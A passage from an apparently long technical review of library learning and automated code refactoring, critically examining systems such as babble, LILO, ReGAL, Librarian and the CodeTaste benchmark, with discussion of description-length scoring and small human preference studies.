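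The main example in the babble paper shows how much superficial differences in code can affect compression. Three drawing programs with 208 nodes (symbols in the program tree) shrink to 72 once a function for drawing a polygon of any size replaces the repeated parts. Some of the original polygons contain a pointless instruction to scale the shape by 1. Deleting those instructions shortens the programs to 196 nodes, but compression by matching symbols then reaches only 81. The polygons without a scaling step no longer match the others, so this method finds a less useful function. With the equation "any figure equals itself scaled by 1", babble recovers the better function and reaches 72 again.

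So a tidier starting point led to a worse library, and two equivalent codebases could get different scores for reasons unrelated to how much code they could share. A language model used for scoring tolerates some variation, such as renamed variables, but it has no list of equations to guarantee this.

### LILO and the value of names

Stitch gives its functions names like `fn_42`. The names don't affect the symbol count, but they made a large difference when a language model used the functions. *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) added OpenAI's Codex to the cycle to write programs alongside a DreamCoder-style search, and Stitch compressed the solutions. Another language model then wrote a name and a short description for each new function, based on examples of its use. For example, it gave the name `vowel_regex` to a function that matched any of five letters.

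Grand and colleagues removed these parts in turn. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved, averaged over three runs, for editing text, answering questions about simple scenes, and drawing with the Logo language.

| System | Text | Scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| With unnamed library | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| With named and documented library | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
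| Language model and search, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| Full LILO | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

Giving the model a compressed but unnamed library made it worse at all three. (The paper gives the first drop as 30.6 points, which is the difference between the best runs; the difference between the averages is 22.9.) Grand and colleagues suspect that rewriting the example programs with anonymous functions worked like deliberate obfuscation. Adding names and descriptions recovered some of the loss on text and most of it on scenes, but none on drawing. Even then, the model did no better than it had without a library.

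The full LILO system did best, but the fair comparison is with the version that also has search. LILO leads that version by less than one point on text and scenes, and by 11 points on drawing, where the standard deviation between LILO's runs is 22 points.

A further experiment tested each frozen library with a plain search that used no language. The search solved about 51%, 94% and 31% of the problems with the unnamed libraries that had hurt the language model, compared with 22%, 29% and 1% with the basic functions. Compression therefore produced abstractions that worked on new problems, at least for a search whose speed depends directly on program length. Codex needed more from a library than shorter programs, and a human programmer probably would too.

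### ReGAL's refactoring without compression

*ReGAL* (Stengel-Eskin, Prasad and Bansal, 2024) uses a language model, GPT-3.5, instead of a compression search to find helper functions. It groups similar problems and gives the model a batch of their Python solutions. The model proposes helpers and rewrites the solutions to use them. ReGAL runs each rewritten program, keeps the helpers from those that still give the original result, and lets the model retry the failures with the error messages. It periodically asks the model to repair helpers that fail some of their tests and deletes those that fail too often. ReGAL does not calculate a description length, although later experiments have used one to rank its output.

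The libraries helped other models solve new problems. Compared with a baseline given the same number of worked examples, they raised the accuracy of CodeLlama-13B, an open model, from 45.6% to 57.1% on drawing, from 42.8% to 68.9% on questions about dates, and from 18.8% to 26.9% on a crafting game. The biggest gain came on dates, where the helpers tended to wrap a single operation under a clear name, such as `get_date_one_year_ago`. A function like that probably saves few or no symbols, so its value must come mostly from its name. The model rarely used helpers until it was prompted to think about which ones might be relevant.

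### The dispute over reuse

Higher accuracy doesn't prove that a system is reusing its library. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) looked for reuse in two language-model systems with reported gains in mathematics. LEGO-Prover writes formal proofs and saves lemmas, which are small proved statements, for later proofs. It had learned over 20,000 lemmas, but in the published logs of its successful proofs, exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions. TroVE answers questions by writing Python and saves helper functions. Across 3,201 questions it kept 15 functions, and correct solutions reused only two of them, a test for perfect squares once and a test for primes twice.

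Disabling reuse did little harm. Without it, TroVE did better in three of the four subjects tested, and LEGO-Prover solved one fewer problem, though its test used only 12 problems. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the mathematics questions were too varied for a library to help, since Python's standard packages already cover most of what they share.

Follow-up work traced the gains to extra computing. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell et al., 2025) gave the plain model the same 15 attempts per question that TroVE gets, and its accuracy rose from the reported 12% to 24%. TroVE reached 25% after an error in its code was corrected, which was not significantly higher than the plain model. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) reran LEGO-Prover with newer models and also looked for looser reuse, such as copying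 a lemma with small edits. Proofs did borrow from lemmas, but a given lemma was hardly ever useful twice. With GPT-4o, LEGO-Prover scored 29.3% against a simpler system's 23.1% when both had the same number of attempts, and 23.8% against 23.1% at equal cost.

These results count strongly against libraries that a language model fills as it goes along. They are weaker evidence about compression, because neither system uses it to choose functions. A function used only once always lengthens the code, so description length should detect this failure, and a system that minimised the two-part sum would have discarded nearly everything in these libraries.

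In *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, Li and Ellis (2024), the second of whom was also first author of the DreamCoder paper, trained a language model on the Logo drawing problems without a learned library. The model solved 90% of the test set, more than DreamCoder, LILO or ReGAL. A library may therefore no longer be necessary if the aim is only to solve such problems, and the remaining reason to have one is that somebody has to read and change the code.

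More recent work with agents found more benefit from reuse, but of procedures written in English rather than code. Lei, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience*, extracted procedures that recurred at least three times in an agent's successful attempts at reasoning and planning tasks. They stored each as an English description, which a separate call to the model carries out. Average accuracy on new problems rose from 38.8% to 67.4% with DeepSeek-V3 and from 68.2% to 77.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The same procedures rewritten as Python functions did worse in nine of ten settings. Some of these procedures, such as judging a suspect's alibi, are hard to write as Python functions, so this result may not apply to ordinary software.

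### Generated programs and missing judges

The benchmarks probably make compression look more effective than it is. Cao and colleagues suspect that a program generated their drawing dataset from functions that people had designed, such as "scaled polygon", which would explain the pointless scaling by 1. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues say that the Logo problems were built from shapes like the ones ReGAL found. Such data already has a good factorisation, and compression only has to recover it. Code in a working repository may not have one, and its requirements change.

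These experiments also didn't ask programmers to rate the libraries. Cao and colleagues concede that it is "generally hard to quantify" whether their polygon function is the best abstraction, so they measure compression instead. Their results therefore can't also be evidence that compression tracks quality. Where researchers inspected the libraries, they found both familiar functions, like `map`, and odd ones. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues note that ReGAL's abstractions are not always those a person would choose. In LILO's drawing library, one description says that a length doubles when it stays constant. This error would mislead a reader but wouldn't change Stitch's symbol count.

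## Refactoring experiments scored by a language model

Counting symbols works for small formal languages, but most software is written in languages like Python, where the same idea can be written in many ways and names matter. In *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, Kovačič and colleagues used Librarian to apply the two-part sum to Python, measuring both parts with a language model.

The work has two main versions, which share the main competition results but differ in other experiments. In the earlier one, Kovačič and colleagues ran Librarian on human solutions to programming competitions and tried coding agents on repositories that agents had written. The later version drops those repositories from the MiniCode benchmark and adds production code from Hugging Face, a company that publishes widely used machine-learning libraries.

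### How Librarian works

Librarian minimises the following score for a library 𝓛 and rewritten programs ρ′:

$$\ell(\mathcal{L}, \{\rho'_n\}) = \begin{cases} -\log p(\mathcal{L}) + \sum_n -\log p(\rho'_n \mid \mathcal{L}) & \text{if no program loses a test} \\ \infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

It starts by grouping programs that are likely to share something. A language model writes a short description of each program, and a clustering algorithm groups similar descriptions. ReGAL clustered descriptions of the problems instead, but competition problems are often worded to hide the method a solution needs. When Kovačič and colleagues clustered 4,596 solutions both ways, using descriptions of the code gave groups with more uniform topics, such as trees or graphs.

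Librarian then takes three programs at a time. A model picks functions that might help from the library built so far. OpenAI's o4-mini receives these functions with the three programs and writes eight candidate refactorings, each with its own new helper functions. Librarian discards the candidates that pass fewer tests than the original code, and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scores the rest. Librarian adds the new functions from the best candidate to the library, or keeps the original code if it discarded all eight. It never merges or removes functions later, so an early mistake stays in the library.

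A block repeated in different programs counts in full each time until the library contains it. The library's copy has this effect even if it is inside a function that no other program can use. Suppose the shop's programs share a block of 30 tokens and have 10 other tokens each. As in the earlier example, a new token takes 1 nat and a token copied from the context takes 0.05. The original code takes 120 nats.

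With `read_rows`, the library takes 38 nats (8 of them for the definition) and each program takes 10 plus a call, which makes 68 nats plus three calls. With `order_total`, the library takes 48 nats and `orders.py` becomes a single call. The other two programs keep their copies of the block, but each copy takes 1.5 nats because the same text is in the library. The total is 71 nats plus one call. `order_total`, the narrower function, therefore scores better unless a call takes less than 1.5 nats. A real scoring model would give different numbers, but the formula doesn't guarantee that the more reusable function scores better.

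### Comparing four objectives

Librarian can use any score to choose among its candidates. In the later version, Kovačič and colleagues compared description length, token count, cyclomatic complexity and the maintainability index on 15 tasks, each with three competition programs. They also varied K, the number of candidates. The score has no effect when K is 1 and has more influence as K grows.

Choosing by description length or token count did not consistently improve the two older metrics, and choosing by the older metrics did not consistently shorten the code. This partly contradicts the earlier version, in which Kovačič and colleagues compared three objectives on six collections and found that minimising description length also reduced cyclomatic complexity. The two measures can easily diverge because, if total complexity is the sum over all functions, each new function adds one to it,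 and extraction lowers the total only if it removes enough duplicated decisions.

Libraries optimized for description length were reused more than those optimized for any other objective, with about eight calls per task and 2.2 calls per function. A token count also rewards reuse. One possible reason for the difference is that the scoring model assigns high probability to function names that are already in its context, so a call adds little to the description length and even small functions are worth calling.

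Counting calls also has limits as a measure of quality. One of the libraries that Librarian selected includes `read_ints`, a one-line function that reads a row of numbers. It receives 5 of the 11 calls that the three programs make to the library. The function is sensible but probably saves little work for anyone who has to change the programs later. Kovačič and colleagues also ran a small study with a more direct test, asking programmers which version they preferred.

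### Results on competition programs

With eight candidates per group, Librarian reduced the description length of the competition programs to 0.53 of the original and their token count to 0.66. (The text of the later version also gives a 44% reduction in tokens, which doesn't match the 0.66 ratio.) The refactored programs passed 90.67% of their tests, an improvement of 6.33 percentage points.

Surprise per token fell by roughly a fifth, since 0.53 divided by 0.66 is about 0.80. Some of this drop probably comes from context rather than better code. The scoring model reads each refactored program after a library of related Python, but reads the original programs with no library before them. Even an unchanged program should be more predictable after related code. In the earlier version, an agent using OpenAI's codex-mini reached a ratio of 0.87 even though its code had slightly more tokens than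 the original. Scoring the original programs after the same library would show how much of the improvement comes from context.

The higher pass rate means that o4-mini fixed some bugs while refactoring, which goes beyond refactoring in Fowler's sense. The pass rate is also only weak evidence that the rest of the programs' behaviour stayed the same, because Librarian used the same tests to select the refactorings.

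### A published pair of refactorings

Kovačič and colleagues print two pairs of refactorings in full. The pair below had the largest difference in description length among the candidates for its group, and Librarian selected Version 2. All three programs use the exclusive or (xor) of two numbers, which has a 1 in each binary position where the numbers differ.

| Program | Helpers in Version 1 | Helpers in Version 2 |
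|---|---|---|
| Order the numbers 0 to *n* to maximise a sum of xors | `compute_full_mask`, `build_max_beauty_perm` | `compute_complement` |
| Match numbers with keys to make each xor small | `build_trie`, `trie_pop_min_xor` | `trie_add`, `trie_find_min_xor` |
| Find the shortest list with a given xor and sum | `solve_xor_sum` | none |

Version 1 moves the whole solution of the first program into `build_max_beauty_perm`. The program then reads a number, calls the function and prints the result, much as `orders.py` did with `order_total`. Version 2 extracts only `compute_complement`, which flips the binary digits of a number (5 is 101, so it becomes 010, or 2). Version 2's helpers for the second program also accept numbers of any length, while Version 1 fixes the length at 30 binary digits. Kovačič and colleagues conclude that Version 2's functions are more generally useful, which seems right.

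However, sharing helpers between programs can't explain the difference in score, because each helper in both versions is used by only one program. Part of the difference may come from documentation. Version 1 has a short description inside each helper and Version 2 has none, so Version 2 has less text to encode.

The missing description matters in one case. The program may use each key only once, so the function that finds the best key also removes it. Version 1 calls this function `trie_pop_min_xor` ("pop" is a common programming term for taking an item out) and mentions the removal in its description. Version 2 calls it `trie_find_min_xor`, which suggests that it only looks for a key, so someone who reused it might not expect keys to disappear. Version 2 has the better score and is more general overall, but its name for this function is worse.

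### Functions with a single use

Librarian's libraries averaged 10.3 functions with 5.17 calls each, but 38% of the functions were called only once. A typical library therefore had about four functions with one call each and six averaging nearly eight. It is hard to judge how widely the programs shared those functions, because the later version describes a task as ten programs in one place, while its benchmark statistics imply thirty.

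A function used only once always adds to a symbol count. Kovačič and colleagues argue that it can still shorten the code's description under a language model if it divides the program more naturally. They add that libraries written by humans also contain rarely used functions, and call these functions "a feature, not a bug".

The argument is sound in principle, since programmers sometimes extract a step just to name it, and the result may be easier for a scoring model to predict. But Librarian doesn't test whether any particular function makes the code easier to predict. It chooses between complete refactorings, so a function that lengthens the description can remain if the others shorten it enough. If every candidate contains single-use functions, as both versions of the xor programs do, Librarian can't choose a version without them. Putting each single-use function back into its caller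 and scoring the code again would show which ones shorten the description.

In their instructions for the human study, Kovačič and colleagues warned against helpers that were essentially the original program moved into a function. `build_max_beauty_perm` and `compute_complement` are each used once, but only the first fits that description. So the number of uses alone doesn't separate good functions from bad ones.

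The other 62% of functions were used more than once, while almost nothing was reused in the libraries that Berlot-Attwell and colleagues examined. They called for observing reuse directly instead of inferring it from accuracy, and Librarian's call counts measure it directly for the programs it rewrote.

### New problems and production code

Kovačič and colleagues tested whether the libraries help with new problems on two of ReGAL's tasks, drawing in Logo and answering questions about dates. They used ReGAL's clustering and model, GPT-3.5, but sampled five refactorings each time and kept the one with the shortest description. The share of unseen problems solved rose from 49.3% to 69.9% on Logo and from 90.2% to 94.7% on dates.

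Berlot-Attwell and colleagues' objection about extra computing applies only partly here, because the extra sampling happens while the system builds the library and doesn't give the model more attempts at each new problem. But the comparison with ReGAL changes two things at once, because the system samples five refactorings and ranks them by description length, and ReGAL does neither. Picking at random among the samples that pass their tests might produce some of the same gain.

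The Hugging Face experiments in the later version used much larger programs. Hugging Face's Transformers library contains language and vision models, and many of its files implement similar models, such as LLaMA and Qwen2. Kovačič and colleagues chose ten files averaging 538 lines and had Claude Code write 15 refactorings for each group of five. The description length fell to 67.2% of the original, and the code still passed all of Hugging Face's integration tests. The three best refactorings had an average of 18 shared functions and classes, such as attention layers, each called 4.59 times on average.

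They then used a library from one group of five models to refactor the other group, whose description length fell to 73% of the original. This is some evidence that the abstractions were not specific to the first group. A new requirement would be a harder test, because the second group consisted of existing models of the same kind.

The scoring model may have seen the original files during training, because they are public and widely copied. That would make the originals look more predictable and the improvement look smaller than it is. But some of the repetition may be useful, because a researcher can read a self-contained model file without following imports to other files. Kovačič and colleagues consider the new code much cleaner, but that is their own judgment.

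They also refactored Diffusers, Hugging Face's library of image-generation models. The best refactorings averaged 12.3 functions for the code that schedules the generation steps and 17 functions and classes for the neural networks, with an average of 3 to 3.5 calls each. Each refactoring took about 30 minutes to write and test, so 15 candidates would take 7.5 hours if run one after another.

### Agent-written repositories in 2025

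Refactoring the repositories in the earlier version was much less successful. To create them, Kovačič and colleagues had language models invent a software library, imagine different people who might need it, and write a separate version of the library for each person. These versions overlapped by design, so they should have had plenty of code to share. Claude Code planned each refactoring, and either Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex carried it out.

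Almost every refactoring made the code longer to describe. Across the reported collections, description length rose to between about 120% and 910% of the original. On the ten large collections, it averaged 152% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 143% with the newer Claude Sonnet 4. Kovačič and colleagues didn't run Librarian's full procedure here because the individual refactorings were too poor.

Description length rose roughly with the number of lines of code in the large collections, but often did not in the small ones, as these examples show.

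| Collection | Agent writing the code | Logical lines | Description length, % of original | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| datapipe | Claude Code | 474 → 1,084 | 910 | all passed |
| config_schema | Codex | 949 → 626 | 210 | all passed |
| cli_tools | Codex | 875 → 5,848 | 310 | failed to run |

In the second case, the code lost a third of its logical lines, became less complex and passed all its tests, yet its description length doubled. Description length includes comments, which the count of logical lines leaves out, so added comments may explain part of the increase. They seem less likely to explain the ninefold increase in the first case. These numbers are probably weak evidence unless the code is also examined.

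In one example from the datapipe code, Claude Code rewrote a function it had just imported. Other agents ignored the plan or stopped before they refactored everything. Kovačič and colleagues suspect that developers trained some of these agents only to produce correct code, which would give them little reason to change a program that already passes.

### Experiments with 2026 models

Agents have since become much better at writing libraries. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents designed libraries from a list of required capabilities. Three less capable agents then used each library to write programs (242 across 15 tasks). The score is the square of the share of tests passed, multiplied by a measure of how simple the programs are compared with an expert's. Programs scored 48.9 with libraries by Claude Opus 5.5, 46.6 with established human-written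 libraries and 34.4 with no library.

This score resembles the second term of the two-part sum, the length of the programs given the library. It leaves out the length of the library, so a bloated library could score well if it had the right functions. The designers also saw only two or three of the programs for each task in advance, so the score tests prospective compression.

Some of the 2025 problems remain. On 11 of the 15 tasks, the agents largely reproduced the design of the existing human library. The agents using the libraries also kept rewriting functions that were already available. In a sample of 180 programs, Orlanski and colleagues found that 41% of the lines the agents rebuilt duplicated something in the library that was hidden or broken. A separate analysis attributed most of the excess code to rigid or awkward interfaces, and only 14% to missing capabilities.

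In *Super Library Agent*, Sung, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran Librarian with a 2026 model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The model wrote groups of eight related websites, and Librarian then extracted a shared library from each group. Description length, again measured with a 7B Qwen 2.5 model, fell only slightly, from 34,875 to 33,919 (a ratio of 0.97). On groups of four programs that reproduce research papers, it rose slightly, from 30,342 to 30,400.

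The small gain may be due partly to the websites themselves, which averaged nearly 1,200 lines. Librarian moved only about 220 lines of each group into the library. Sung and colleagues also changed the formula so that the scoring model reads each file after the files it directly imports. The original code is scored the same way, so the refactored code should gain less from having extra context.

The researchers then ran a test closer to maintenance. They wrote a new policy for each group of websites, such as a common rule for checking contact forms, and had an agent apply it. Their own system builds the library as the websites arrive and uses short descriptions of the code to find shared parts. They also tried two simpler versions of it.

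| Method | Description length | Lines of code | Lines added for the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate websites | 34,875 | 9,393 | 936 |
| Librarian | 33,919 | 8,973 | 522 |
| Simple shared library | 35,103 | 9,133 | 632 |
| Simple library with clustering | 34,675 | 8,786 | 380 |
| Full system | 34,195 | 8,552 | 256 |

All the shared libraries were associated with smaller changes, but description length didn't predict how much smaller. Librarian had the shortest description and needed twice as many new lines as the full system. Line count was a slightly better predictor, since the full system had the lowest line count and needed the fewest new lines. With only five methods, the result is suggestive at most.

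The comparison with separate websites isn't quite fair either, because each separate website had its own agent, while one agent updated all the websites that shared a library. Only 22 of the 522 lines added after Librarian's refactoring went into the library, so part of the saving may come from having a single agent do the work. The updated Librarian websites also met fewer of the new requirements, 76.9% against 81.9%.

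Another experiment by Sung and colleagues shows that the score can miss repeated code. When they didn't tell the agent which functions call which, it often left old code behind after switching a website to the library. The total grew from 8,552 lines to 9,068, giving a maintainer 516 more lines to read, but description length stayed almost the same (34,195 and 34,166). The formula would give this result if much of the leftover code resembled library functions.

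## Which refactorings programmers prefer

A more direct way to check a score is to compare it with what programmers choose. Researchers can ask programmers which of two versions of the same code is better (a stated preference), or look at changes developers made to their own projects (a revealed preference). The two studies that compare description length with programmers' opinions are small. CodeTaste, a benchmark built from developers' own refactorings, doesn't calculate description length.

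### The two Librarian studies

*Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* reports both opinion studies. For the later one, Kovačič and colleagues reused the 15 groups of three competition programs they had used to compare objectives. They produced refactored versions of each group, optimized for description length, token count or the maintainability index. Participants saw the original programs and two of these versions, both of which passed all the tests, and picked the version they thought was better.

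Fourteen participants made 129 choices. Description length came first, token count second and the maintainability index third, but only the difference between description length and the maintainability index was statistically significant. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* puts the result more strongly in its NeurIPS 2025 abstract, which says description length "best aligns with developer preferences". This matches the ranking, but the study didn't establish that description length aligns with programmers' preferences better than token count does.

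The earlier version had a smaller study, in which four judges compared 19 pairs of refactorings, each made up of three rewritten programs and their library. Description length again matched the judges' choices best, and token count was a reasonable substitute.

The judges were all co-authors of the paper. They didn't know the scores, but they knew what the paper was about and could see which version was shorter, so the blinding was only partial. The pairs also included the refactorings with the highest and lowest description lengths. Telling these extremes apart is easier than ranking the candidates in between, and Librarian needs a score that can identify the best of several decent candidates.

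Nineteen pairs are also too few to tell two similar metrics apart. A metric would have to agree with the judges on at least 15 of the 19 before an ordinary statistical test could distinguish it from chance. Pairs where description length and token count favour the same version don't help show which metric is the better guide.

### What the judges had to look for

Kovačič and colleagues told the four judges that the most important criterion was whether the extracted functions were "actually reusable and not too specific". Judges had to consider whether a different program could use the functions, and not assume that a short main program made a refactoring better. The other criteria included readability, ease of modification and how well the functions could be combined, and judges could add their own.

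One of the printed pairs, which involves three programs, shows how much this guidance could matter. One program finds the cheapest routes through a network when a traveller pays for two roads at a time, another finds an ordinary shortest route, and the third counts jumps along a list of numbers.

Version 2 moves the entire two-road search into a function called `dijkstra_special` (after Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard route-finding method) and the entire jump count into `compute_min_moves_opposite_parity`, which leaves very short main programs. Version 1 keeps the two-road search in its own program. The functions it extracts are more general, such as one that measures how far each point is from the nearest of several starting points. Two of Version 1's helpers are used by more than one program, compared with one in Version 2, a function that reads a row of numbers.

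Librarian chose Version 1, and a judge who followed the instructions would probably do the same. A programmer without instructions might like the short main programs of Version 2.

The judges were likely to agree with description length to some extent, because reusability was their main criterion and libraries chosen by description length had turned out to be the most reused. Programmers asked which version they would rather maintain might give a different order. The instructions didn't always favour compression, though, since the warning about short main programs counts against functions like `order_total`, which Librarian's formula can sometimes reward.

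Judges also had to disregard comments, because language models often add them superficially and anyone can add them later. But comments still count toward description length. If one version has 60 more tokens of comments, at 2 bits each, its description is 120 bits longer, even though the judges have to ignore those comments. This adds noise to the comparison, so description length may track people's views of code structure better than the results suggest.

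It also means judges could not object when code with less documentation scored better. For example, a judge comparing the two xor versions would have had to ignore the missing comment about removed keys.

### How much 129 judgments can show

If the later study divided its judgments equally, each of the three comparisons had 43. One side would then need at least 29 wins (67%) to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. So participants probably preferred description length to the maintainability index by about two to one or more, and the other two comparisons were probably closer.

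Token count could still be a worse measure than description length. If programmers in general would choose the version with the shorter description 60% of the time, a comparison with 43 judgments would detect that preference only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 200 judgments.

These figures are approximate and probably too optimistic, because the judgments are not independent. Each participant made about nine, and someone who likes small functions will tend to choose them every time. Judgments of the same programs are also related. With 43 judgments of 15 groups of programs, about three people judged each pair, and if one version was obviously better, they would all have chosen it. The table gives rough thresholds under different assumptions.

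| Assumption | Wins needed | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 43 independent judgments | 29 of 43 | 67% |
| The same, with a stricter level because there are three comparisons | 30 of 43 | 70% |
| Everyone agrees about each pair, leaving 15 independent results | 12 of 15 | 80% |

The last row is an extreme case, but it matters when applying the result to other code. More participants would give a better estimate of what people think about these 15 groups of programs, but wouldn't show whether people would think the same about a web server or a payroll system.

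The maintainability index is also a weak baseline because it ignores repetition between files. A refactoring picked at random from those that passed the tests would be a more useful baseline. Neither study made that comparison, so we don't know how much programmers gain when a system selects by description length instead of taking the first version that works.

### Whose refactorings the judges compared

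Humans wrote the original competition programs, but a language model wrote every refactoring that the judges saw. The studies therefore support the fairly specific claim that programmers, given a few model-written refactorings of the same programs, tend to prefer those with shorter descriptions.

The studies didn't compare a model's refactoring with a human's. Programmers might prefer a human's version even if it takes more bits to describe, perhaps because its names and divisions match how they think about the problem. The studies also didn't start from agent-written code, which might contain different kinds of repetition, or comments that change the score without affecting anyone's opinion of the structure.

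Each refactoring was also chosen from only about eight candidates. If one candidate in 1,000 gets a short description through some trick that programmers would dislike, at most about eight in 1,000 chosen refactorings will contain that trick. The judges' preferences are therefore weak evidence about code from an agent that revises its work hundreds of times to improve the score.

An older study, *RePOR* (Morales, Khomh and Antoniol, 2018), compared human and automatic refactorings. It tested a tool that removes common design faults and asked developers to work with the results. For three of the five types of fault, developers couldn't tell whether a person or the tool had done the refactoring. They preferred the human versions only for Blob classes, which are classes that do too many things.

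The tool predates language models, so the result doesn't directly apply to agents. The researchers also gave some of the new pieces of code artificial names to make the comparison fair, which removed one possible advantage of human refactorings. The exception is still interesting because breaking up a Blob means deciding which parts of the code belong together, and a measure of factorisations is supposed to help with that kind of decision.

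### What developers did in their own projects

*CodeTaste*, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, tests whether agents make the same refactoring choices as human developers. The researchers searched GitHub projects for commits that changed at least 45 files and had messages suggesting a refactoring. The word "deduplicate" counted strongly in favour of a commit, while "fix" ruled it out. They kept 100 refactorings from 87 projects in six programming languages. On average, these changed about 92 files and 2,605 lines.

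An agent receives the code from before the human refactoring and one of two task descriptions. The detailed description averages about 1,900 characters and specifies what to change. The vague one averages 38 characters and gives only an area to work on, such as "Improve internal organization and naming".

The benchmark scores the result with the project's own tests, about 1,640 per task, and with static rules, which are patterns that a program can look for in code without running it. In one task, developers had replaced a general JavaScript helper, `useStoreSelector`, with separate helpers for different kinds of data. One rule checks that the code no longer calls the old helper. Another looks for a new helper whose name begins with `use` and ends with `Store`, so both `useSettingStore` and `useSystemStore` satisfy it.

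A language model wrote the rules from the detailed description and the original code, without seeing the developers' new code. The researchers then kept only rules that the original code broke and the developers' version satisfied. The average task has 81 rules, of which 63 describe patterns that should disappear and 18 describe patterns that should appear. The alignment score for one task is

$$\text{alignment} = \text{pass} \times \frac{\text{rules satisfied}}{\text{all rules}}$$

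where pass is 1 if the tests show no significant regression and 0 otherwise. An agent that satisfies 60 of 80 rules scores 75% if the tests pass and nothing if they don't. Leaving the code alone also scores zero, since the original code breaks every rule.

*CodeTaste* reports the following average alignment, in percent. In the last two columns, agents had only the vague description but wrote one or more plans before changing any code.

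| Agent | Detailed description | Vague description | One plan first | Best of several plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69.6 | 7.9 | 15.1 | 20.6 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 34.4 | 7.2 | 9.8 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.1 | 6.2 | 10.7 | 10.1 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 30.5 | 7.0 | 3.4 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3 | 10.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

GPT-5.2 fell from 69.6% to 7.9% because, with the vague description, it made different changes from the developers, and usually much smaller ones. It edited about 630 lines per task, compared with nearly 2,000 when it had detailed instructions. The fall wasn't due to broken code, since its code passed the tests in 87% of tasks with the vague description and 76% with the detailed instructions.

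Writing a plan first almost doubled GPT-5.2's score. For the last column, each agent wrote five plans, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the one closest to the developers' refactoring. The researchers call it an oracle because it used the detailed description to choose. Nobody has such an oracle for a new refactoring, so 20.6% roughly indicates what GPT-5.2 could achieve if something else could pick its best plan equally well.

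Description length is a candidate for that job, but the benchmark doesn't test it. An agent would first have to carry out all five plans, because a plan written in English has no code to score. Better selection might not be enough for other agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no better with the oracle than with a single plan, apparently because its plans were worse when it had to write several.

The public *CodeTaste* leaderboard still lists only these five models, the newest from March 2026, so it doesn't show how much better current agents are at choosing refactorings.

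### Human choice as a rival to compression

The researchers suggest that developers' choices could be used to train agents, which would make human choice an alternative to description length as a standard for refactoring. One advantage is that developers know what their project is likely to need next. They also put a lot of work into changing 92 files, so their choice is probably more informative than a quick vote between two versions of a competition program.

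The two standards would often favor different refactorings. In the *CodeTaste* case studies, the developers of Mockito, a Java testing tool, split one large package into five smaller ones and renamed several classes. The developers of Bytebase, a database tool, added `_ROUTE_` to the names of many constants. Neither change depends mainly on finding repeated code. Longer names and extra import lines could even increase the description length, although the code may be easier to navigate.

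The standards sometimes agree for reasons unrelated to abstraction. The developers of gqlgen, a Go project, replaced every `interface{}` with `any`, its newer and shorter equivalent. This probably reduced the description length, but it did not change how the code was divided into functions. GPT-5.2 satisfied every rule in this task even with the vague description "Modernize type declarations across the codebase".

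The average size of the changes also suggests that compression is not the main purpose of most large refactorings. Excluding comments, documentation, configuration and similar material, the average human refactoring in the study added 931 lines and removed 1,023, a net reduction of 92 lines, or less than 5% of the lines changed. Most of the work seems to have gone into moving or replacing code.

Line counts are only a rough guide to description length, and an average may hide some refactorings that removed a lot of duplication. Calculating the description-length ratio for each of the 100 human refactorings would be more informative. Ratios mostly below 1 would be some evidence that developers' choices favour compression. Ratios close to 1 would suggest that description length misses much of what developers try to improve.

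The main weakness of using human choices as a standard is that one team's decision is rarely the only good one. When developers of the AWS command-line tool stopped using an outside testing package, they imported its replacement through the project's own test files. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same replacement in 144 of 178 test files but imported the new package directly, and it satisfied only 15.6% of the rules. The work was incomplete, but the researchers concede that penalising the import style was "a bit harsh".

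In the Bytebase task, the vague description was "Refactor routing system". Claude Sonnet 4.5 reorganised the routing on the server, while the developers had worked on routing in the browser. The agent scored zero, although the description did not specify which system to work on.

The researchers used another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to try to remove rules that enforce arbitrary choices. A human expert then checked a random sample of 30 rules requiring certain patterns. The model had kept 19 of these, and the expert considered 5 of the 19 too restrictive. If the sample is typical, about a quarter of the remaining rules of this type still penalise reasonable alternatives. They make up a minority of all the rules, so this probably doesn't explain most of the gap between agents and developers.

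Human choice is also hard to apply to new code, because the benchmark needs a finished human refactoring before it can score an agent's. Description length needs only the code and a scoring model. A commit also doesn't show whether the team was still happy with its decision a year later.

The benchmark also doesn't include a second human developer for comparison. The researchers say they can't predict how high alignment could realistically be when the description is vague. If an experienced developer from outside the project scored only 15% with the same 38-character description, GPT-5.2's 7.9% would look much less like a failure of judgment.

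## How people and models understand code and form abstractions

A programmer can like how code looks and still misread it. The preference studies asked people which refactoring was better but didn't test whether anyone understood it faster or changed it more safely. Other researchers have measured these outcomes more directly, using questions about what code does, recordings of brain activity, and later changes to the same code. None of these experiments applied the two-part sum to working software, so each tests only part of the case for description length.

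### Surprise at a single token

Atoms of confusion are small patterns of legal code that people often misread. One example is `int R = 3 + V1++;`, which sets `R` to 3 plus the old value of `V1` and increases `V1` by one. A clean version does this in two statements, `int R = 3 + V1; V1++;`.

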